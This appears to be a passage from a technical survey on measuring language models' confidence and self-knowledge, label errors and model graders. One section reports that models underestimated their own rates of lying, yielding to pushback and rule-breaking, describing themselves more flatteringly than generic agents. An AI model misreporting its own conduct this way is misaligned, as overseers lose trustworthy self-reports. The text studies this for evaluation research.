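A model's confidence can help a user decide which answers to check even if it does not come from self-knowledge. Low confidence is a useful warning whether the model tried the problem and got stuck or recognised a kind of question that most models get wrong. In six of the seven rows of the table, the average judgement of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own confidence did, so someone with access to several models could use the average instead.

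Private information matters when a person or a program chooses between models. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, but on different questions. Sending each question to the more confident model could raise accuracy above 70%, but only if each model's confidence reflects its own strengths. If both models' confidence reflects the same estimate of difficulty, this method is no better than choosing at random. A benchmark meant to help with such choices should test pairwise calibration among equally accurate models, though a benchmark for users of a single system doesn't need to.

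Some evidence suggests that models contain private information even if they don't report it. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained small classifiers to predict a model's success from its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads a question. Classifiers that used a different model's hidden states usually did just as well. But the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a sign that one would succeed was also a sign that the other would.

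The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now usually gave the better prediction. The advantage was small, at most 0.034 in AUROC when averaged over the network's layers, in a comparison of four models. In mathematics there was no consistent advantage. Selecting these questions may also exaggerate the benefit, because any sign that the other model succeeded is misleading on every one of them. Hidden states do seem to contain some model-specific information about factual questions, but a user who sees only stated confidence may get none of it.

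### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training can make a model's confidence much more informative, though what the model learns depends on the questions. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They defined accuracy as the probability a model gave to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models were tested on different categories from those used in training.

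The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards. Part of this rise may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the untrained models wrote their confidence as a number, while the researchers read the trained models' confidence from an added output.

They then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option over the others:

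Consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

*H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, and *M* is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has a consistency of about 0.88 but an accuracy of 0.01.

On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions were much closer to the training questions. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, their confidence followed consistency again. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence followed consistency more and accuracy less as the questions became less like the training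 data.

On questions similar to its training data, a model had learned how well it does on particular kinds of question, which an outsider could learn from the same results. On unfamiliar questions, it relied on how strongly it favoured one option, which an outsider can estimate by asking the same question repeatedly. Neither kind of information helps detect a firmly held misconception in a new subject. On many of the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B chose the same wrong option almost every time, but it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, for any medical question. A benchmark for a system trained in this way should include questions far from the training data, and enough consistent errors to show whether confidence falls on any of them.

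### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model can also describe its behaviour or what is happening inside it, and no ordinary answer key covers these claims. One way to check them is to ask the model to predict what it will do, run it to see what it does, and test whether another model could have predicted that behaviour equally well.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about simple properties of the answer they would give to a prompt, such as its second character or whether a number would be even. They trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o, the stronger model overall. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama. Extra training examples did not close the gap.

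The advantage appeared only in simple cases. When a model had to predict a property of a longer output, such as the sentiment of a film review it would write, it did no better than always guessing the most common result. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change an answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection. It also controls for how similar two models' predictions are, which is sensible because a comparison model that behaves very differently from the target is easy to beat.

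Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested more consequential behaviour in nine evaluations, including giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules as an agent. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. Each model predicted how often it would show a given behaviour in different situations, and the researchers correlated its predictions with the measured rates.

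| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the items | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, after seeing the items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models were no more accurate when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, but their answers were more flattering. Working from a description, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. The larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves. Training models on their own records improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

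By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped to predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The two findings may be compatible, since an explanation concerns one answer and a rate covers many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report something it computes while processing a single prompt, but that no single prompt makes it compute how often it behaves a certain way across many prompts.

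### Planting a known internal state

A researcher can also create an answer key by altering the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a Claude model's internal activity in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted its average activity for other words. Lindsey used the difference to represent the word's concept and added it to the model's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

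A trial counted as a success if the model gave a coherent reply that reported an injection and named the right concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, so that the model could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The same injections did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards yes can't explain its success.

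This answer key still depends on the human assumption that the added pattern represents the word on its label. When Lindsey injected random patterns, the model sometimes detected them, but nobody could tell whether the names it gave them were right. Another Claude model graded the replies, and its grading could also be wrong.

A more serious objection is that the model may only notice that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything into its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often reported these prompts as injections too. When the researchers gave them a separate option for a manipulated prompt, neither could reliably tell the two apart, so Lindsey's test needs another control. Singh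 and colleagues could not run the test on Claude, because Anthropic does not give outsiders access to its internal activity, so we still don't know what Opus 4.1 was detecting.

They also applied a version of the surface-feature baseline to a related test, in which a model predicts labels that researchers derived from its hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input matched the models' performance. When the researchers randomised the labels to remove their connection to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

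Later work has found more things to control for. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found that open models could detect an injection but often made up which concept had been injected, so a benchmark should score detection and naming separately. Prompt wording can also have a large effect. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection lowered Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, although the same document helped Qwen 32B. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that earlier studies matched random injections to real ones by size but not by how much they disrupted the model, so a model might report an injection simply because it was more disruptive.

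*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a test that doesn't require anyone to interpret free text. The researchers alter the hidden states at one position in the input, or at none, and leave the visible text unchanged. The model has to name the position or answer "none". The researchers know the correct answer, so they can mark every reply right or wrong. A tester could also ask for a probability and score it like any other stated confidence.

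## Errors and disagreement in human labels

Most questions in a self-assessment benchmark have no planted answer, so people have to judge whether a reply was right, and they sometimes make mistakes or disagree. A tester can correct a mistake, but if competent people disagree because a question has no single answer, there may be nothing to correct, and it is not obvious what a confidence of 80% should mean.

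### Where people decide the outcome

For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset about false claims in language models' answers, four experts each labelled the questions in their own field, and reviewers independently checked the labels. Experts and reviewers agreed on 97.6% of the multiple-choice answers before they settled their differences. That is high, but a model that got 97.6% of the questions right would make only as many errors as there were initially disputed answers in the key. Agreement was lower on what kind of error a false answer contained.

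For open-ended questions, someone also has to decide whether the system's answer matches the key. In *VerifyBench* (2025), annotators accepted "alpha" for "α", but they marked a response wrong if the model derived the correct result and then gave a different final answer. Another team could reasonably have given credit for the derivation.

Long answers are harder to mark because one reply can mix true, false and outdated claims. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is a current example of experts grading such answers. Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For this first report, its staff graded repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, and published their own benchmark answers. They graded the chatbots' answers on factuality, transparency,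 timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions.

Several chatbots described rules that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer could be right for a reader in England and wrong for one in Scotland, so its score depends on whether the grader expects it to say where the rule applies. The benchmark answers also need updating whenever a policy changes. In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a study of 15 countries, one group of experts wrote reference descriptions of the topics and a different group scored the chatbots, so nobody graded answers against their own text.

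To test whether a system can locate its own mistakes, people have to find the first wrong step in its reasoning. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking solutions step by step for *Hard2Verify* (2025). *TrajAudit* (2026) covers the work of coding agents. Under its guideline, a step is an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, because exploring several hypotheses is normal. Two careful people could disagree about which step that is.

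### How errors in the key affect the scores

In the invented test of 100 questions, 12 of the 60 answers given at 90% confidence did not match the key. If the key was wrong for six of those 12, correcting it improves all three scores.

| | Original key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Right at 90% confidence | 48 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Right at 60% confidence | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.04 |
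| Brier score | 0.206 | 0.158 |
| AUROC | 0.665 | 0.749 |

The remaining ECE comes entirely from the answers at 60%. The system's confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones better than it seemed to. This was not visible in the original scores, because a right answer marked wrong at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the Brier total, as much as a real mistake would. Meyer and colleagues point out that such a mislabelled answer looks just like the overconfidence the researchers are trying to measure.

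Random marking errors affect some confidence levels more than others. If a share *a* of the answers in a group is really right, and each mark has a chance *e* of being wrong, the measured accuracy is:

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *a* + *e*(1 − 2*a*)

With a 5% label error rate, a group of answers that is actually 90% right appears to be 86% right, and one that is 10% right appears to be 14% right. A group that is 50% right is unaffected. A perfectly calibrated system would therefore look overconfident when it was fairly sure of its answers and underconfident when it thought they were probably wrong. Language models mostly report high confidence, so they are more likely to look overconfident.

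Medical researchers face a similar problem when they judge a diagnostic test against doctors' opinions. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports that unreliable expert readings make a test look less accurate than it is. The size of the error depends on both how unreliable the readings are and how common the condition is.

### Checking the apparent errors

The obvious remedy for labelling errors is to recheck every answer marked wrong, as Meyer and colleagues did for their 100 trivia questions from the public set TriviaQA. Four of DeepSeek Flash's 14 apparent errors were correct answers, as were three of Claude Sonnet 5's 12. The researchers also dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed. These changes raised measured accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek Flash and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Sonnet.

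Some of these mistakes came from the marking software, which failed to match "Hazell" with "James Hazell". In another case the answer key wrongly credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight. A hundred questions are too few to estimate how common such errors are in trivia sets generally, but at least a quarter of each model's apparent errors were not errors, which is enough to distort any measure of how confident a model is when it is wrong.

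Meyer and colleagues found more mistakes in longer text. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave its confidence in each claim. Another model, which did not see the confidence ratings, compared the claims with Wikipedia articles and labelled 20 of the 100 as contradicted. The researchers read those 20 and changed 15 of the labels to "supported" or "insufficient evidence".

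*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models do on statistics exams, used a narrower check, returning to the exam materials only for questions that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two errors among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in the other exams. The check would have missed a wrong answer in the key if two or more models had given that same answer.

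### Why the answers marked right need checking too

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a system's measured accuracy but never lower it. If the person who wrote the answer key believed a popular misconception and the system repeats it, the answer counts as right and nobody rechecks it.

In the running example, suppose that three of the 48 answers marked right at 90% confidence were wrong. A tester who rechecked only the 12 apparent errors would find the right answers that had been marked wrong but would miss these three. The tester would then count 54 right answers out of 60 and conclude that the system was perfectly calibrated at that level. The true count would be 51, or 85%, so the system would still be overconfident by five points.

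In medicine, a similar procedure is called discrepancy analysis. Researchers compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect reference test and do further testing only on the patients for whom the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says the method is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives it as an example of how bias arises when researchers establish the truth for only a small and possibly unrepresentative group of patients.

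A tester can avoid most of this bias by also checking a random sample of the answers marked right. Suppose the tester finds six right answers among the 12 apparent errors, then checks 12 of the 48 apparent successes and finds one that is wrong. At that rate, about four of the 48 would be wrong, so the estimated number of right answers is 48 − 4 + 6 = 50 out of 60, or 83%. An estimate based on one error in a sample of 12 is very rough, and in such a small test it would be better to check all 48.

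For a large dataset, checking a random sample is simpler than rechecking failures. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a dataset of paired cases in which a change to one piece of evidence should alter one condition and leave the others unchanged. Reviewers examined 400 pairs drawn at random from 6,913 and found that 389 of the changes, or 97.25%, did what the researchers intended. Random checks find fewer errors per hour than rechecking failures, but they can be used to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset.

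### Finding suspect labels from many models' answers

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in the answers of 114 models to nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Some questions had factual answers, and others required a model to choose the better of several responses. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the version they used, the probability that a model's answer matches the key is:

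P(match) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* controls how sharply the probability changes with ability. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. The lower limit *c* allows for lucky guesses, and the upper limit *d* is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key.

On a hard question with a correct key, weak models mostly fail and the strongest mostly succeed, so *d* is near 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models are less likely to match it. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the question if 0 gave the better fit.

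Land and Bikel's method flagged 874 questions. Of these, 81% had a wrong label or no clear answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Of the 200 questions it ranked most suspicious, 95% had a wrong label. A much simpler method, which ranks questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5% for its own top 200. A tester could therefore do almost as well at the top of the list with the simpler method, though both methods need results from many models. With only seven models, 71% of the 100 questions that Land and Bikel's method ranked highest had wrong labels, down from 98% with all 114.

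Reading the flagged questions revealed three common causes. Mechanical rules had labelled some responses as better for meeting a formal requirement, even if the alternative served the user's purpose more fully. Other errors had come unchanged from older datasets. The rest were questions with no single best answer. The flagged share ranged from 32% in one set of difficult chat comparisons to less than 1% in sets of school mathematics.

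Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (a model trained to rate responses), agreed with the bad labels on 78% of the flagged preference questions, while similar models did so on 38%. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but they can't tell which. In a self-assessment benchmark, a model that had learned the answer key's mistakes could assign them high confidence and appear both accurate and well calibrated. Checking only the answers marked wrong would miss these mistakes, because they would be marked correct.

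The 95% figure depends on another model, GPT-5.4, which judged which labels were wrong after being given several strong models' assessments. Land and Bikel used this method because they considered it impractical for people to review about 20,000 questions. If strong models make the same mistake, their answers will differ from a correct key, and GPT-5.4 might wrongly mark the key as an error. The method also excludes questions on which all the text-generating models gave the same answer, so it can't flag a wrong key that matches that answer.

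Land and Bikel therefore describe their list as a queue for review, not a set of corrections. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of Humanity's Last Exam, gives models the same limited role. When several strong models repeatedly fail a question, that can trigger a new audit, but experts decide whether the question and its answer are sound.

### When raters disagree and nobody is wrong

Some labels differ because a question has more than one reasonable reading. In natural language inference, people read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither. Careful readers often choose different labels because they make different assumptions about what the writer meant.

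*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a way to tell such differences from mistakes. Four annotators labelled each item and explained their choices. In a second round, they read all the explanations, including their own, and judged whether each one supported its label. A label counted as a valid reading if at least one annotator who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation, and as an error otherwise. People can defend a mistake out of stubbornness, so the researchers also recorded whether most of the other annotators accepted each explanation.

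A benchmark usually keeps only the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that expected calibration error (ECE) makes no sense against such labels. A perfect predictor of human opinion would give 70% to a label that 70% of people would choose. Its most probable label would always be the majority one, so its accuracy would be 100%, but its average confidence would be lower. ECE counts this difference as calibration error. To remove it, the predictor would have to give 100% to the majority label even on items that divide people.

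They demonstrated this on ChaosNLI, a set of inference items with 100 human labels each. A predictor that reported the human votes had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an older language model trained for the task, did better, at 0.14. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

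Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the human votes on each item instead. Their strictest measure is half the sum of the absolute differences:

DistCE = ½ × Σ |*f*(*c*) − *π*(*c*)|

Here *f*(*c*) is the probability that the model gives to label *c*, and *π*(*c*) is the share of people who chose it. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% and the model gives 90%, 10% and 0%, the result is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2. The perfect predictor scores 0. RoBERTa's average was 0.26 before temperature scaling and 0.22 afterwards, so the large improvement in ECE barely brought the model closer to human opinion.

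This measure needs many votes per item. With only one vote, a model would get the best expected score by exaggerating its confidence and putting 100% on the label most annotators would choose. Any measure that uses the unsquared difference between confidence and outcome has this problem.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, agree that majority labels are the wrong target but keep ECE. They draw one person's label at random for each item, treat it as the correct answer, and average the ECE over 100 draws. If 70% of people would choose a label, it is correct in about 70% of the draws, so a confidence of 70% is well calibrated. They argue that this reflects a user's experience when the prediction is compared with one person's judgement.

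Their reply gives ECE a clear meaning on ambiguous items, but there is still a reason to examine individual items, because opposite errors can cancel out within a confidence group. Tao and colleagues partly address this by also comparing the model's probabilities with the human votes on each item, using the Brier score and a logarithmic score.

They also built an artificial example to show how majority labels can mislead. Two of its three groups of data points are unambiguous. In the third, 70% of the labels are of one kind and 30% of another, so every point has the same majority label. They trained a small neural network on the majority labels and recalibrated it with temperature scaling.

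| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| ECE against the majority label | 3.25% | 1.11% |
| ECE against the spread of labels | 6.26% | 9.64% |

Temperature scaling raised the network's confidence, with a temperature of 0.62, because the network's top answer on ambiguous data points always matched the majority label. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence on 100 such data points. It is right on all 100 according to the majority label, so it looks slightly underconfident, but it is right on only about 70 according to individual people's labels, which makes it overconfident by 25 percentage points. Two other standard recalibration methods had the same effect.

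The harm was smaller on real data. For a version of RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, temperature scaling with majority labels reduced the ECE, measured against the spread of human labels, from 27.8% to 10.6%. When Tao and colleagues instead used one randomly chosen person's label per item, the ECE fell to 2.8%. One label per item is enough to fit the temperature because the differences between people average out over many items. However, a single label can't show which items are ambiguous, and it has to come from a random rater because a label agreed after discussion would hide the disagreement.

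*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that, where disagreement is legitimate, the spread of labels is itself the ground truth. If an item splits people 60 to 40, a model should report 60% confidence in the majority label rather than 100%. This makes sense for judgements such as whether a request is polite, but it would be a mistake on factual questions. If 40% of raters wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that answers "Canberra" should not lower its confidence to 60%.

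The tester therefore has to decide whether each item has a correct answer or depends on readers' judgement, and word the request to match. "How likely is your answer to be correct?" suits a question about the capital of Australia, but "What share of readers would agree with your answer?" is better for a question about politeness. If the system estimates one of these quantities and the tester scores the other, the system will look miscalibrated even if its estimate is perfect.

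### A labelling procedure

Labelling starts with written rules for borderline cases. For *TrajAudit*, two annotators and a more experienced arbiter each drafted criteria and then combined them into one guideline. The two annotators separately applied it to the whole dataset, and the arbiter settled the disagreements they could not resolve. A short trial on answers outside the test usually reveals cases that the rules don't cover.

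Raters should not see the system's stated confidence, because a claim of 99% may persuade them that the answer is right. They should not see one another's labels either. The three reviewers in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* also worked without the reference result or any model's judgement. The answer key is harder to hide from people who match free-form answers to it, but a separate group can test whether the key is right by answering the questions without it.

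The next step is to measure agreement, before the raters discuss anything. The plain percentage can be misleading when most answers are right. Suppose two raters each mark 90 of 100 answers right, and they agree on 85 right answers and five wrong ones. Their agreement is 90%, but 15 answers have at least one "wrong" mark and the raters agree on only five of those. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

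κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.90. The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. AUROC measures discrimination, which depends on which answers are wrong, so an AUROC calculated from either rater's labels would be doubtful. Even a high kappa does not guarantee accuracy, since raters with the same training can share a misconception.

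The tester should keep every rater's original label. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for signs of stroke in head scans, had only the final labels that two readers agreed on, so its researchers could not calculate how often the readers had disagreed. They had to repeat their analysis under a range of assumed error rates. Individual labels also let the tester use the spread of opinion later, as Tao and colleagues do.

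The reviewers in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* settled disagreements by rereading the text and the instructions, and recorded their reasons. A majority vote is quicker. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), three people marked the first wrong step in each piece of reasoning, and the researchers kept only the items on which at least two agreed. They report how often two agreed and how often all three did, which helps readers judge the labels. But the discarded items may be those with the subtlest mistakes, so a model could look better at finding its errors than it would on the full set.

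Raters won't be able to decide some items, and they need a separate label for these. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* distinguishes such items from those whose correct answer is "unknown". If the correct answer is "unknown", a system that says the evidence is insufficient may be right, but an item the raters can't decide has no outcome to compare with the system's report.

The tester should decide how to score undecidable items before seeing the results, and then report how much those items could change them. Meyer and colleagues' test of biographies ended with 83 claims labelled as supported, five as contradicted and 12 as having insufficient evidence. Without those 12, DeepSeek Flash was right on 94% of its claims and its average confidence was about 91%, so it looked slightly underconfident. Its accuracy over all 100 claims would be 95% if the 12 were all true and 83% if they were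 all false. In the second case, the model would look overconfident unless it had given those 12 claims very low confidence.

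## How many human labels are needed, and when a model can grade instead

Careful human labels are expensive, so a tester with thousands of answers can usually have people check only some of them. Alternatively, a language model can act as a model grader and decide whether each answer is correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods by calculating how many human labels each needs for the same precision. It mainly considers overall accuracy, which takes fewer labels to measure than calibration does.

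### Checking a random sample

If people check answers drawn at random, the number of labels they need is:

*n* = *θ*(1 − *θ*) / *τ*²

Estimating a system's accuracy takes *θ*(1 − *θ*)/*τ*² labels, where *θ* is the share of answers that are right and *τ* is the standard error the tester will accept. For an accuracy of 80% and a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, that is 0.16 / 0.025² = 256 labels. The estimate would then fall within about five points of the truth in 95% of samples. Halving the standard error would take four times as many labels, or 1,024.

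The tester doesn't know the accuracy beforehand, so the safe assumption is 50%, which requires the most labels, 400. Choi and colleagues also give a stricter rule that holds for any accuracy. It requires 738 labels to guarantee that the estimate is off by five points or more at most 5% of the time. Errors that large were rarer than that in their simulations, so the rule is cautious. Adding labels reduces only chance error, not the distortion caused by mistakes in the labels.

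### Sampling by stated confidence

A tester can often estimate accuracy better by dividing the answers into groups with similar stated confidence and checking a random sample from each. The estimate is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

Suppose the system from the running example answers 1,000 questions, giving 90% confidence on 600 and 60% on the other 400. People check 60 answers from the first group and find 48 right, then check 40 from the second and find 20 right. The estimated overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 68%. The system's confidence figures are too high, but this doesn't affect the estimate because they only determine which group each answer is in. Grouping the answers makes the estimate more precise if the groups differ in accuracy.

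Checking only the answers the system was unsure about does not establish its overall accuracy. If people checked all 400 answers at 60% confidence, they would find 200 right, but the other 600 could be all wrong or all right, so the overall accuracy could be anything from 20% to 80%. A tester who assumed that the confident answers were all right would report 80% and miss about 120 errors.

Confident errors are common. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems from six labs, found that 120 of 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more out of 100, and only 15 had a stated confidence below 50.

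Choi and colleagues simulated sampling by confidence using GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 80.54% of which were correct. The benchmark's answer key gave them every outcome, so they could draw 5,000 samples and measure the typical error of the estimates. With 200 labels, that error was 4.56 percentage points when they divided the labels equally among the confidence groups and 2.46 points when they divided them in proportion to group size.

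Splitting the labels equally among the groups did badly because most answers were in the high-confidence groups. Suppose one of five groups contains 90% of the answers, and 85% of those are right. An equal split of 200 labels gives that group 40, and the group alone then adds about 5.1 points to the standard error. If it gets 180 labels, in proportion to its size, it adds only 2.4.

By the formula above, a plain random sample of 200 answers would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so much of the drop from 4.56 to 2.46 comes from avoiding a poor allocation of the labels. Using confidence saved about a fifth of the labels compared with plain random sampling. The best possible allocation also gives more labels to groups with accuracy near 50%, but it reduced the error only slightly further, to 2.41 points. It requires knowing each group's accuracy in advance, though a tester can estimate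 this from a small pilot sample.

### Correcting a model grader

A model grader can mark every answer, but the share it accepts is not the system's accuracy. Two error rates connect them. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate, *α*, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The total share it accepts, *q*, is *sθ* + *α*(1 − *θ*), so the true accuracy is:

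*θ* = (*q* − *α*) / (*s* − *α*)

Epidemiologists have long used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.30, and it accepts 80% of a system's answers. The system's corrected accuracy is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 77%. The grader agrees with the truth on 89% of the answers, which is less impressive than it sounds because a grader that accepted every answer would agree on 77% and provide no information.

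The correction needs human labels because someone has to measure the two error rates. Any uncertainty in them grows when the formula divides by *s* − *α*, which is 0.65 in this case. Choi and colleagues calculate how many labels direct checking needs for each label the grader needs, assuming that automated grading is free and unlimited:

*η* = *θ*(1 − *θ*)(*s* − *α*)² / [*θ*√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − *θ*)√(*α*(1 − *α*))]²

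For this grader, the ratio is about 1.00. Reaching a standard error of 2.5 points takes 284 labels with direct checking and 283 with the grader. Even that saving of one label is unrealistic, because the 283 labels have to include about 109 wrong answers, and people would have to check about 470 random answers to find that many.

Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another without an answer key, giving 56 pairings, and few of the graders did better. Only six pairings had a ratio above 1 on MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 grading Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, with a ratio of 1.45 and 89% agreement. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the key on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but its ratio was 0.25, so using it would take four times as many human labels as direct checking.

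The agreement rate hides the difference because it combines two kinds of error. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a grader's marks with human marks on legal questions. The grader, which had the official answers, agreed with people 88.3% of the time and rarely accepted a wrong answer. The table compares it with the invented grader, and the last three rows are calculated from the published percentages.

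| | Invented grader | Legal grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human or true labels | 89% | 88% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Answers accepted | 80% | 62% |
| True accuracy | 77% | 72% |
| Labels for direct checking | 284 | 323 |
| Labels with the error-rate correction | 283 | 225 |
| Labels with prediction-powered inference | 151 | 138 |

The legal grader is the more useful one because its errors are easier to correct, even though its raw acceptance rate is ten points too low.

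### A more efficient correction

The last row of the table uses a different method, prediction-powered inference, which changes the conclusion about the invented grader. The error-rate correction uses human labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. But if people label a random sample of the system's answers, the share they mark correct is already an estimate of the system's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference starts from that estimate and uses the grader to adjust it.

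For example, suppose people judge 75% of the sampled answers correct, and the grader accepts 78% of the sample and 80% of all the answers. The sample was probably a little harder than the rest, so the estimate should rise. For the invented grader, the best adjustment is to add 0.72 of the two-point difference, which gives 76.4%. For a useless grader, the best adjustment is zero.

The result for the 56 pairings therefore applies to one method of correction. A grader that saves no labels with that method may still save some with a better one, although estimating the size of the adjustment from a small sample adds some error. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a grader is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades, no method of removing its bias can save more than half of the human labels. In the paper's experiments, larger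 savings were rare and occurred only when leading models graded much weaker ones. A tester evaluating the newest model may not have a stronger one to grade it.

### Why each model needs its own labels

Measuring a grader's error rates on one model and reusing them for others can save work, but it can also produce badly wrong estimates. Fiedler (2026) gives an example in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the grader and one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

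The grader was much worse at judging Gemma than Qwen. The difference between its sensitivity and false-positive rate was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 15 points was too large. Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates for every model, with margins of error, and making weaker claims when a grader barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

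*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a grader's error rates vary partly because it tends to accept wrong answers that it would also have given. This inflates the measured accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same developer.

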